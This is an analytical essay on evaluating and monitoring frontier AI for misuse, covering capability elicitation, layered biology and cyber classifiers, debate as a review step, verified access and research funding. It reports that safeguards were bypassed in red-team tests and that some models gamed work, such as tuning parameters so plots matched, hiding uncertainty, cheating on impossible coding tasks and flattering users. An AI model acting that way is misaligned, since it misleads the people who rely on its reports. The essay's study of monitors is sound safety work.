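OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate. But Wallace and colleagues note that they might have underestimated the model because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and an attacker might gain from teaching the model more facts before the final training.

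OpenAI's finding that repeated attempts and larger budgets added little may also not hold for newer models. AISI found that extra compute rarely changed cyber results before November 2025, whereas newer models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

### Which tests need better judges

Many of these tests don't need a human judge. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a program checks whether the model has found the hidden text. A sceptic of oversight research could also point out that the largest recent improvements in measured capability came from better harnesses and bigger budgets, or from removing refusals, none of which required better labels or better graders.

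This objection is mostly right in cybersecurity, but someone still has to decide whether a successful run was legitimate, and METR's three estimates show how much the result can depend on that decision. Automatic scoring is less common in other fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs involve measures of success that no algorithm can score. In OpenAI's biology tests, AI models graded the written answers, using experts' notes in one case. If such a grader rejects an unusual but correct answer, the test underestimates the model's ability even though the model neither refused nor cheated.

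A skilled team of human testers, or red team, might make new methods unnecessary. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are individually more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. This argument is persuasive for lone attackers, but less so for a government with its own experts.

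An adversary also needs more than skill at getting answers. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their computing resources, and whether they know enough to write good prompts and assess the output. A novice who can't tell a sound plan from a plausible one has an oversight problem of their own, so an expert red team may overestimate what that novice could achieve. But a real attacker can try a plan and see what happens, while a red team has to work with harmless substitutes and judge the rest on paper. The estimate depends more on the quality of that judgement when the team can learn less from safe experiments.

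### How much elicitation is enough

Nobody can prove that a better prompt or training method does not exist. But if hidden goals are ruled out, evaluators can reasonably stop once they match what a plausible adversary could do, without having to find everything the model could conceivably do. This is close to the standard in the European code of practice.

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model continues to solve harder tasks as the computing limit rises. If it does, the score at the current limit is too low. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which should fall as the budget becomes large enough for the model to finish, then rise again when extra computing only prolongs attempts that will fail. The lowest point shows which budget yields the most successes per dollar, though a rich attacker might spend more. In its guidelines,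 AISI also asks researchers to report techniques that failed, so that others can see what has already been tried.

These checks cover only the techniques that evaluators know about. A future harness could raise a score as much as the Provider Adapter did for GPT-6 Astra. METR has published research intended to inform a safety margin for such later improvements. But too large a margin would make harmless models look dangerous, and the example protocol from METR (2024) is designed to avoid being overly conservative. Neither a levelled-off curve nor a long list of failed techniques establishes how large the margin should be.

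If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can start with a moderate margin and repeat the tests as techniques improve. Redwood Research recommends this but doubts that any team could represent the whole machine learning research community, which will eventually be able to work on an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has to choose the margin before release and can't change it afterwards.

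## Judging requests whose danger only an expert can see

A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers can refuse individual requests, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. In biology and computer security, however, telling dangerous requests from harmless ones can take a specialist.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A reviewer with no training in biology would probably take this for homework or vaccine research, and would usually be right. A virologist would know that the answer could also interest someone who intends harm. Reviewers also mistake legitimate requests for dangerous ones. A request for code that makes a program crash can sound like an attack, but people who repair software routinely reproduce crashes. Before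 the release of GPT-5.5, outside advisers told OpenAI that much of this work should remain available if users confine it to their own systems, open-source code or lab environments, and to defensive results.

Neither mistake requires a model to hide anything, and any bad intent is the user's, so the problem remains in full under both the narrow and the strict assumptions. The model may also know more than the reviewer. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its written biology tests. The model can therefore always serve as the expert, and the difficulty is how a less knowledgeable reviewer can use its knowledge.

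### Monitoring in layers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, then add monitors in case the training fails. OpenAI described its monitors for biology in July 2025, in the system card for ChatGPT agent. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

1. A fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology at all.
2. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares it with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it.
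3. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for accounts that seem to be seeking a weapon. They can ban the user and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

The list of threats has three main levels. The highest covers weapons-related help with almost no legitimate use, and the lowest covers general scientific explanations. The middle level, which OpenAI calls high-risk dual use, includes practical help with designing or growing a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine developers also need such help, so most of the difficult decisions are at this level.

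OpenAI now applies the same two-stage design to computer security. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as the model writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check confirms it or rules it out.

In the published results, recall is the share of relevant texts that a monitor flagged, and precision is the share of flagged texts that were relevant.

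| Monitor | What it had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, fast classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning model | Dangerous biology, in hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6, whole system | High-risk biology, in hard cases | 94.8% | Not published |
| GPT-5.6, whole system | High-risk computer security, in hard cases | 81.6% | Not published |

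The last two rows come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, so its monitors presumably do better on ordinary traffic. The test sets also differ, so the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% is not a measured improvement.

Precision is even harder to interpret because it depends on what share of the examples are dangerous. If half of the hard biology cases for ChatGPT agent were dangerous, a precision of 64.7% would mean the monitor also flagged about 46% of the others. If only 30% were dangerous, it would have flagged about 20% of the others. OpenAI says it deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous conversations.

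In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports an outside test that measured both kinds of error. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

All of these figures depend on somebody knowing which requests are dangerous. OpenAI had biologists label the hard cases for ChatGPT agent and compare their standards, but it acknowledges that experts do not fully agree about dual-use technology. Some of the monitor's "errors" may therefore be cases on which two virologists would disagree.

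### Specialised filters and general models

Companies also sell filters that other developers can put in front of a model. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares several of these filters with general models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plainly worded prompts and over 5,000 disguised versions. The table shows the share of plainly worded harmful prompts each system caught in two of the 11 categories, and the share of all harmless prompts it flagged.

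| System | Type | Weapons of mass destruction | Malware and hacking | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 100% | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Filter built on GPT-3.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised filter | 63.3% | 90.0% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised filter | 0% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
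| LLM Guard | Specialised filter | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |

The last two filters reacted to the patterns of known attacks, which a direct question about a weapon does not contain. Mariaccia and colleagues call this specification gaming because the filters had learned to detect what an attack looks like instead of harm.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging by the percentages, each category has about 30 prompts, and a system that caught all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of such prompts in general. More importantly, GPT-4 sorted the prompts and two AI safety experts then reviewed them, so the benchmark consists mostly of prompts whose danger a well-informed person without a biology degree can recognise. It gives little information about dangers that only a virologist would notice.

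*BELLS-O*, a 2026 successor by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, tested 28 systems from 17 providers and found a different ranking. On ordinary content moderation, the best specialised filters now caught about 95% of harmful content and the leading general models about 94%, and both wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless content. The filters were five to ten times faster and cost about a tenth as much. General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, but they cost 10 to 50 times more. A developer therefore has good reason to use a cheap filter first and keep a general model for cases where broad knowledge matters.

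A model may also answer a request that it can recognise as dangerous. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful in a separate query, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This behaviour doesn't require a hidden goal. A developer can catch some of these prompts by asking the model to classify them as a separate step.

### Making the first monitor cheap

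A monitor that reads everything has to be cheap to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%. The researchers tried to reduce this by reusing calculations the main model already performs. They either trained a probe on the model's internal activity or retrained only a copy of its last layer.

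These monitors were tested on prompts that sought information about biological weapons. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier about a quarter of the main model's size. The best probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, and some took almost no compute to run.

A cheap monitor can also decide which prompts an expensive one reads. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two monitors and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first passes on, the average cost of a harmless prompt is

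*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

For example, if a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the full model and passes 2% of harmless prompts to a monitor that uses as much compute as the full model, monitoring adds an average of about 2.1% to the compute needed for a harmless prompt. In the experiment, the best pairs used less than a tenth as much compute as the compute-intensive monitor alone and performed about equally well.

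Some pairs did slightly better than the larger monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two made different mistakes, so the probe dismissed many harmless prompts that the larger monitor would have flagged. But nobody in the study attacked the new monitors directly. A dangerous prompt that the first monitor dismisses never reaches the second, so error rates measured on a fixed set of prompts may be lower than they would be under attack.

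### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would flag 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second review keeps 90% of the flagged harmful requests and 2% of the flagged harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 200 harmless requests remain.

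| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the filter | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| After the second review | About 86 | About 200 | About 30% |

The calculation is the same as for a judge who accepts or rejects answers, except that the "right answers" are now extremely rare. If a specialist needed ten minutes per alarm, checking all of the filter's alarms would take almost 1,700 hours, while checking only those that remained after the second review would take less than 50.

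A developer would find it very hard to get the same result from the filter alone. For 30% of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 95% of harmful requests, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 45,000. If it flagged 2% of harmless requests, the upper limit for the best systems in BELLS-O, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms for every 95 correct ones.

The second review's two error rates also matter for different reasons. If the review kept 1% of harmless alarms instead of 2%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 30% to 46%. If it kept every harmful request instead of 90%, the share would rise only to 32%, but nine or ten more harmful requests would reach the specialist. A developer that bans users after an alarm should worry most about the harmless alarms the review keeps, while one trying to prevent a single catastrophic answer should worry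 most about the harmful requests it misses.

### Two advocates before a non-specialist

Critique or debate could serve as the second review. Suppose the filter flags the question about viral surface proteins. One model argues that an answer would help someone cause harm. Another argues that the question fits a specific kind of legitimate work and points out how much of the answer is in ordinary textbooks. A reviewer who is not a biologist reads both arguments, checks what they can, and allows the answer, refuses it, or asks a specialist.

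A reviewer who can ask a specialist has a much easier task. They only have to dismiss nearly all of the false alarms without dismissing many real ones, rather than recognise every danger. Many false alarms should be easy to dismiss once explained. For example, if one advocate says that a technique is taught in an undergraduate course, the reviewer can look it up.

Claims about danger are harder to check. To show that a question concerns a difficult step in making a weapon, an advocate might have to describe the step, and the description could be hazardous. OpenAI keeps its scenarios for new biological threats private for this reason. The advocate could refer to an entry in a restricted list instead, but the reviewer would have to take more on trust. Debates about contracts or proofs don't have this limitation.

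Fixed roles would also be a problem because only about 1% of the filter's alarms are correct. A model that always had to argue for danger would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. If it argued well enough that the reviewer kept 5% of harmless alarms instead of 2%, about 500 harmless alarms would remain instead of 200, and the share of kept alarms that were correct would fall from 30% to 15%. The experiments on debate suggest it would be better for both models to form their own opinion first, and for either to be allowed to say that it sees no danger. The reviewer would then hear arguments only about the cases where the models disagreed, but would miss any mistake that both models made.

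Under the narrow assumption, a developer also has to train the advocates carefully, because a model rewarded whenever it persuaded the reviewer would learn to exaggerate. Specialists' verdicts would be a better reward, but specialists normally see only the alarms the reviewer kept. In the example, the reviewer dismisses about 9,800 alarms, of which nine or ten are harmful. A specialist who examined 100 of these at random would have only about a 9% chance of finding a harmful one. To learn how often the reviewer dismisses real dangers, the developer would have to mix in requests specialists had already labelled.

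No published work seems to test debate or critique on requests whose danger only an expert can see. The nearest work concerns content that most people can judge. *MV-Debate* (2025) presents a system for detecting harmful social media posts that combine text and images. Several models assess a post from different angles, a judge model scores their answers, and another model checks their reasoning and suggests revisions. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a paper on content moderation, cites an earlier system that simulates a debate about whether a text is hate speech. *RedDebate* (2025) uses debate to make models' own answers safer rather than to judge users' requests.

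A direct test would be a form of sandwiching. Specialists would label a set of requests, and non-specialists would judge them alone, with one model's opinion, with a critique, or after a debate. Researchers would have to measure how often harmless requests are flagged and how often dangerous ones are missed. Most of the requests would have to be harmless, as most requests that trigger real alarms are. The test would also need to include a strong model deciding alone, since OpenAI's reasoning monitor already does roughly that. If that model did as well as non-specialists did after a debate, the remaining reason for a human reviewer would be that someone should be accountable for a decision to ban a user or call the police.

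### When the user is the adversary

In most debate experiments, the researchers supply an honest question and one of the models may mislead the judge. In misuse monitoring, the user writes the question and may try to mislead any person or model that reads it. A developer that has ruled out hidden goals can trust its models more, but it still can't assume that the text users give them is honest.

Suppose a user claims to work at a vaccine laboratory. If both advocates believe this, they will agree that the request is legitimate, but their agreement will be no evidence that it is. Wybitul points out that users can easily invent such context. The advocates should therefore separate the request from the user's claims about themselves, so that the reviewer can ignore those claims or have someone verify them. The theoretical guarantees for debate do not help here, because they protect a judge only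 from dishonest debaters, and in this case the user may be the one lying.

Using varied safeguards gives some protection. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes several monitors based on different models, some of which see only the request or only the answer. A malicious user would have to mislead all of them. OpenAI similarly keeps GPT-5.6's training to refuse biological requests separate from its classifiers, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail together.

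Another approach is to judge the answer instead of the user's motives. OpenAI introduced this method, called safe completion, with GPT-5. The model may explain a dual-use topic in general terms but should leave out details that would give real help to someone malicious. The user's stated purpose then matters less, but someone still needs the expertise to know which details to leave out.

Tests by outsiders suggest how much effort a determined user might need to get past a model's safeguards, which recall on a fixed set of examples cannot measure. AISI's experts took six hours to find one method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious computer security request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from checking the final version. Before Astra's release, four private organisations looked for such methods and found none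 that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. A debate used for review would have to pass similar tests.

### Many conversations, one account

Much of the danger may be spread across many requests. OpenAI expects that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated help over weeks or months, and that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that filters can miss a harmful project if each part of it looks harmless. A reviewer would have to consider all the activity on an account, but nobody can read months of conversations from every suspicious user.

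Amplification suits this problem. One model could summarise each conversation and another could combine the summaries for the reviewer, much as GPT-3 summarised books in OpenAI's experiment.

As with the books, details can get lost between the parts. If the first model reports only alarming requests, it will leave out the harmless-looking ones that a reviewer needs to see together. It would also have to record routine facts, such as which organisms and techniques a user asked about. Specialists could decide once which facts are worth recording, and non-specialists could then review the accounts.

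Repetition helps the monitor too. Redwood Research supposes that a biological weapon requires 100 requests, and that a monitor catches each one with a probability of only 5% while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests for a human expert. The chance of catching the user at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

However, an innocent user who makes 100 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the developer waits for three alarms before it reviews an account, the chance of catching the malicious user falls to 88%, but the chance of reviewing the innocent one falls to about 0.015%. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, about 6% of the reviewed accounts belong to malicious users, compared with 0.01% if a single alarm triggers a review.

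These figures assume that the alarms are independent, but for some users they are not. A scientist who studies dangerous viruses will repeatedly set off the monitor for the same innocent reason. A simple count of alarms would single out this scientist, whereas a good summary could show that the requests belong to an ordinary research project. The calculation also fails if a few very good answers are enough to cause harm. Redwood Research doubts that so few answers would help much but recognises that its argument may depend on this.

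In 2025, OpenAI considered it unlikely that users could assemble dangerous information bit by bit from ChatGPT agent. It relied on a test in which people without biological training took two one-hour quizzes, and the model had no large effect on their scores. That is weak evidence about a project lasting months, and the models have improved greatly since. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI was giving its monitors more context for high-risk users in computer security. No published experiment seems to have measured how much account summaries improve the monitors' judgements.

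### Asking who the user is

The most serious objection to all of this is that the text often doesn't reveal a user's intent. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask the same question in the same words, and debating those words won't tell them apart. In a deliberate test, OpenAI's enforcement team once reviewed and banned accounts whose text was as dangerous as it looked, but which belonged to the company's own red-teamers.

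Wybitul therefore argues for verified access. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and users must pass a check before the system answers questions in a restricted category. For moderate risks, an identity check costing less than $2 might be enough. For high risks, the user might need a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

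OpenAI already runs programmes of this kind for biology and computer security. One of them, Daybreak Blue, gives verified security workers fewer restrictions. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. These tests measure how much verified users gain, not how well the programme keeps criminals out. Still, a monitor seems unlikely to give verified users the same gain by reading requests more carefully.

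Even with verification, the system still has to judge which category a request belongs to, although this is much easier than judging whether the user means harm. People can steal identities, and verified researchers can misuse their access, so OpenAI continues to monitor users in its programmes. Some legitimate users have no suitable certificate, perhaps because their country doesn't issue one, and others have good reasons to remain anonymous. For these people, a better review of the request itself may be the only alternative to a refusal.

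The objection therefore greatly reduces the number of cases in which debate or critique would be useful, but leaves two important groups: unverified users with borderline requests, and verified users whose requests no longer match the work they described. For the second group, a reviewer can compare the requests with a trustworthy statement of purpose.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Few requests reach the second review, which weakens the objection that it would cost too much. If a debate cost 100 times as much as answering a request, but only 0.1% of requests led to one, debates would add about 10% to the developer's running costs, and using a single critique instead would add less.

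Delay is more of a problem. Few users would mind a one-minute debate if it affected one harmless request in a thousand, but a human reviewer might take hours. The users who waited would mostly be biologists and security workers, who ask the questions that set off the filter. Wybitul suggests that borderline answers could get an extra safety review before users see them, which would add to the delay. Developers could instead send these answers immediately and review them afterwards, but only where a single answer could not do much harm.

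Privacy is harder to protect. Redwood Research thinks users of powerful models should expect about as much privacy as they have when they email a contractor. Wybitul worries about surveillance and leaks once a developer can connect requests with real identities, and recommends tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which analyses how people use a model while protecting their privacy. A debate about one flagged request intrudes little further, since the filter has already scanned it. Summaries of whole accounts intrude much more, because they cover many harmless conversations. A developer could summarise only accounts with several alarms, but would then miss any project whose individual requests never raised an alarm.

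## Whether companies would do this research anyway

Developers already pay for monitors to judge what their users request, and they have even clearer reasons to pay for methods that catch a model's errors. A government or a charity might therefore doubt that this research needs its money. If no model has hidden goals, the objection runs as follows:

1. Customers pay more for AI systems whose work is reliable.
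2. Companies therefore fund methods that make the work reliable.
3. Public or charitable money for the same methods adds little.
4. Such money may even do harm, because methods that make models more reliable can also make them more capable.

The objection that a scheming model would keep its customers happy until it was too late doesn't apply if AI systems have no hidden goals.

### The case that this is product research

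Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of their plan because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against them as against human mistakes. They list four remedies: more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, automatic checks on actions, and deployment in stages. Companies will make systems more capable for profit, and none of the other three remedies obviously requires research on debate or amplification.

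However, the DeepMind plan covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. A faulty contract falls far below that, so leaving mistakes out of the plan doesn't imply that somebody else will deal with them. Testing also works only if the testers can recognise a failure, and it may take a specialist to see that a contract clause is void, whereas anyone can see that a power line has burnt out.

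A forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, argues that the research looks mostly like capabilities research. It says developers should not build systems such as an "AI CEO", and should stick to simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge without AI help. On that view, a method for supervising harder tasks mainly helps developers build systems they should not build. A commenter adds that once the problem becomes tractable, any profit-seeking company would make it a top priority, so safety researchers should work on something else. The commenter makes an exception for supervision on specific matters of human values, such as wellbeing.

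Another commenter defends the research, mostly by arguing that larger models are the main danger and that getting more use out of a model of fixed size could reduce the risk of deceptive alignment. Most of this defence no longer applies if models have no hidden goals. The part that still applies under the narrow assumption is that increasingly capable models would learn to manipulate measurements if developers could train them only on results they can measure in the world. But ruling out hidden goals also weakens the original post. Its author later said the main problem was circularity, because the argument that a system is safe relies on the assistant that helped supervise it already being safe.

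### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such disputes by measurement. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method for language models had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
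2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

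A correlation of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
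| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people of different age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues used the tests QuALITY and GPQA to represent scalable oversight because researchers often use them in oversight experiments. They found that scores on the two tests had correlations of 91.6% and 77.2% with the amount of computing used to train the models. They conclude that the tests measure little beyond general capability, and that many oversight methods developed on such tests are repackaged ways of improving it.

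The figures support the first conclusion much better than the second. QuALITY and GPQA are sets of questions, and the correlations are based on how well models answer them alone. Oversight experiments use the same questions to measure how much a method improves a judge's verdicts. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, for instance, people who consulted the model did about ten points better on QuALITY than the model alone. A better model would probably have raised both scores, but the difference between them came from how people used the model.

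Researchers can separate the two effects by testing different methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. Across language models, the score mostly reflects accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

Their warning still deserves attention because higher accuracy alone doesn't show that supervision improved. Even in the better-controlled experiment by Elasky and colleagues, general ability may explain part of the benefit from critics.

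The sycophancy result is some evidence against the objection. If customers reward reliability, developers should want to remove flattery, yet the more capable models of the time flattered more. The correlation doesn't explain why, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but general progress evidently did not fix the problem by itself.

### Errors that customers cannot see

Customers can reward reliability only if they can recognise it. Suppose a model makes *e* errors in every thousand contracts, customers notice a share *q* of them, and each noticed error costs the developer an amount *L* in refunds and lost business. The errors then cost the developer

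*e* × *q* × *L*

In an invented example, a system makes 20 errors per thousand contracts, customers notice 5% of them, and each noticed error costs the developer $20,000. The developer then loses $20,000 per thousand contracts. Halving the number of errors would save it only $10,000, even if each error cost the client $1 million. Halving the share of errors that customers notice would save the same amount. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it if the system is trained on customers' approval. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, this kind of training raised approval while correctness barely changed.

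A reply to Redwood Research's essay on misaligned behaviour quotes the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used Claude to write a paper. He found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later it produced a convincing plot of the uncertainty in a result, but it had left out one source of uncertainty for being too large and had smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. By then, Claude no longer found any mistakes when he asked it to check. Schwartz decided he had to verify every step himself, which a customer without his training could not have done.

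Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, writes in the essay that models seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at the work itself, especially where the work is hard to check. He bases this mostly on his own use of the models, which is unusually demanding, so it is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

Customers do have some protection. A law firm that buys thousands of contract reviews can pay an expert to examine a sample, and specialist companies can check a model's work before they resell it. One reply to the essay, from a person who runs an AI security company, says that models that find no real flaw in a customer's code report trivial ones instead, which the company has to work around. Another reply points out that a strategy memo nobody can evaluate today may be much easier to evaluate in six months, and that developers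 already receive some of this delayed feedback through complaints and follow-up questions.

Developers also respond to faults that customers notice. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.7 improved on many of the behaviours in the essay, though by the company's own figures the model still often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

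### Companies as their own customers

The best argument that companies would do this research anyway is that a company using its models to develop new ones is itself harmed by their errors. Redwood Research's essay accepts that developers will have to solve much of the problem before they can fully automate AI research. But how much this helps with other work depends on how they solve it.

| What companies might rely on | Likely effect on safety research that is hard to check |
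|---|---|
| Good labels for AI research tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little improvement |
| Training models to excel on easily measured goals | No help |
| Methods like scalable oversight, on tasks where people mostly agree | Helps with some of it |
| General methods that carry good performance over to new tasks | Probably solves most or all of the problem if models do not scheme |

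The last row supports the objection, because its condition holds whether or not AI systems have hidden goals. If companies find a sufficiently general method, they will have solved the problem for everyone as a by-product, but nobody knows whether they will find one. Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives might help a lot but won't be enough, because they do little to encourage good autonomous work on very confusing conceptual questions. He adds that companies might fail even by their own commercial standards.

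Companies already pay for some of this research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran many of the experiments on critics, debate and weak labels. But a company may fund research because some of its employees care about safety, rather than because it expects to sell the results. According to Ren and colleagues, scalable oversight had gained support among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who belonged to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, while the wider AI research community showed limited interest. If such employees left or changed their minds about the risks, the funding might not last.

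OpenAI's Superalignment team is an example from 2024. Jan Leike, its former co-head, said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", as quoted by Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety. The team was apparently then disbanded. The episode shows that a company's general interest in reliability does not guarantee computing time for a particular research group. It is not evidence that OpenAI neglects research with an obvious market, since this was only one team and its work went beyond making products reliable.

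### People who are not customers

The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually aren't customers of the developer whose model helped the attacker, so they can't take their business elsewhere. But when a monitor wrongly refuses a biologist, the developer loses a paying user. A developer that considered only sales would therefore favor monitors that rarely bother customers, even if those monitors missed more dangerous requests.

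Companies also worry about lawsuits, regulation and their reputation, and some accept safeguards that inconvenience their customers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused dangerous biology requests more often than its predecessor did, and it also refused harmless ones more often. But these worries give companies a reason for caution only if someone outside the company can tell whether its safeguards work.

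Regulators and outside evaluators therefore need judges of their own. A developer may gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so an evaluator who used the developer's private grader would depend on the party with the most to gain from the grader's errors. Even when developers act in good faith, testers who work with the people building the safeguards may share their blind spots, so Shah and colleagues suggest using a separate internal team or external partners.

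Outside evaluators can't buy the tools they need if companies keep them private, and there are too few of them to attract sellers. Public money is clearly useful here if it pays for methods that others can inspect and use. It would be much less useful if developers published their methods and outsiders only had to test them.

### The cost of faster progress

Greenblatt also takes the fourth premise seriously. He thinks some work on these problems would mostly make AI companies more successful, which he considers bad because it speeds up capabilities progress. He would rather have companies move some of their capabilities effort towards reducing sloppy work. He thinks safety researchers should concentrate on tasks that are very hard to check, and avoid work that a company would soon have done anyway.

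Without hidden goals, faster progress is less dangerous because it no longer brings scheming models closer, but it can still help criminals before defences are ready. Elicitation research carries the same risk. Shah and colleagues warn that a new technique discovered outside a developer could suddenly give users of a released model abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Publishing such a technique also informs attackers, so evaluators may have to share some results only with trusted testers, even though this makes the results less useful to other evaluators.

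### Research on scheming as a rival

In a reply to Redwood Research's essay, an employee of an AI company says that the safety community invests too much in research on scheming relative to scalable oversight. The writer sees no sign that current models subvert their training, consistently pursue malign goals or try to influence the world covertly, though many people had thought that models this capable might. To the writer, the faults the essay describes look more like learned habits, which are easier to detect.

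The writer does not conclude that scheming is unlikely in future models. The main worry, more than unreliable products, is that developers will fail to make AI systems good at work that is hard to evaluate, such as alignment research or advice during a period of very rapid AI progress. Customers would do little to prevent that failure. The writer concedes that work on handing safety research over to AI blends into ordinary capabilities work.

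Greenblatt only partly agrees. He thinks researchers have invested too little both in making AI better at extremely hard-to-check work and in limiting the damage a scheming model could do. He has no strong view on whether scheming gets too much attention overall. This disagreement depends almost entirely on whether AI systems might have hidden goals. If they have none, research on scheming has no purpose, and oversight is automatically the better choice of the two. A funder who assumes this should instead compare oversight with other ways to prevent misuse.

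### Other ways to spend money against misuse

Better judgement of requests doesn't help once someone has stolen the model, because the thief can often remove its safeguards with further training. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to limit how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without someone else's approval. Developers have a commercial reason to protect the weights from competitors, but perhaps not well enough to stop a hostile government, and strict security can slow their work. The objection that companies would pay anyway therefore also applies to part of the spending on security.

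Unlike better monitors, access control can verify who users are, which can reveal something about their intentions beyond what the text of a request shows. Money could also go to defences outside the AI company, such as using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly. These defences would help even if an attacker had full access to a model.

Making safeguards harder to get round competes most directly with better judgement. Let *j* be the share of malicious users who evade the monitor altogether, and *r* the share of the others whom it catches. The share who succeed is

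*j* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *r*)

The following figures are invented, with *r* at 80% to start.

| Users who evade the monitor | Malicious users who succeed | If the monitor misses half as many of the rest | If half as many users evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 5% | 24% | 14.5% | 22% |

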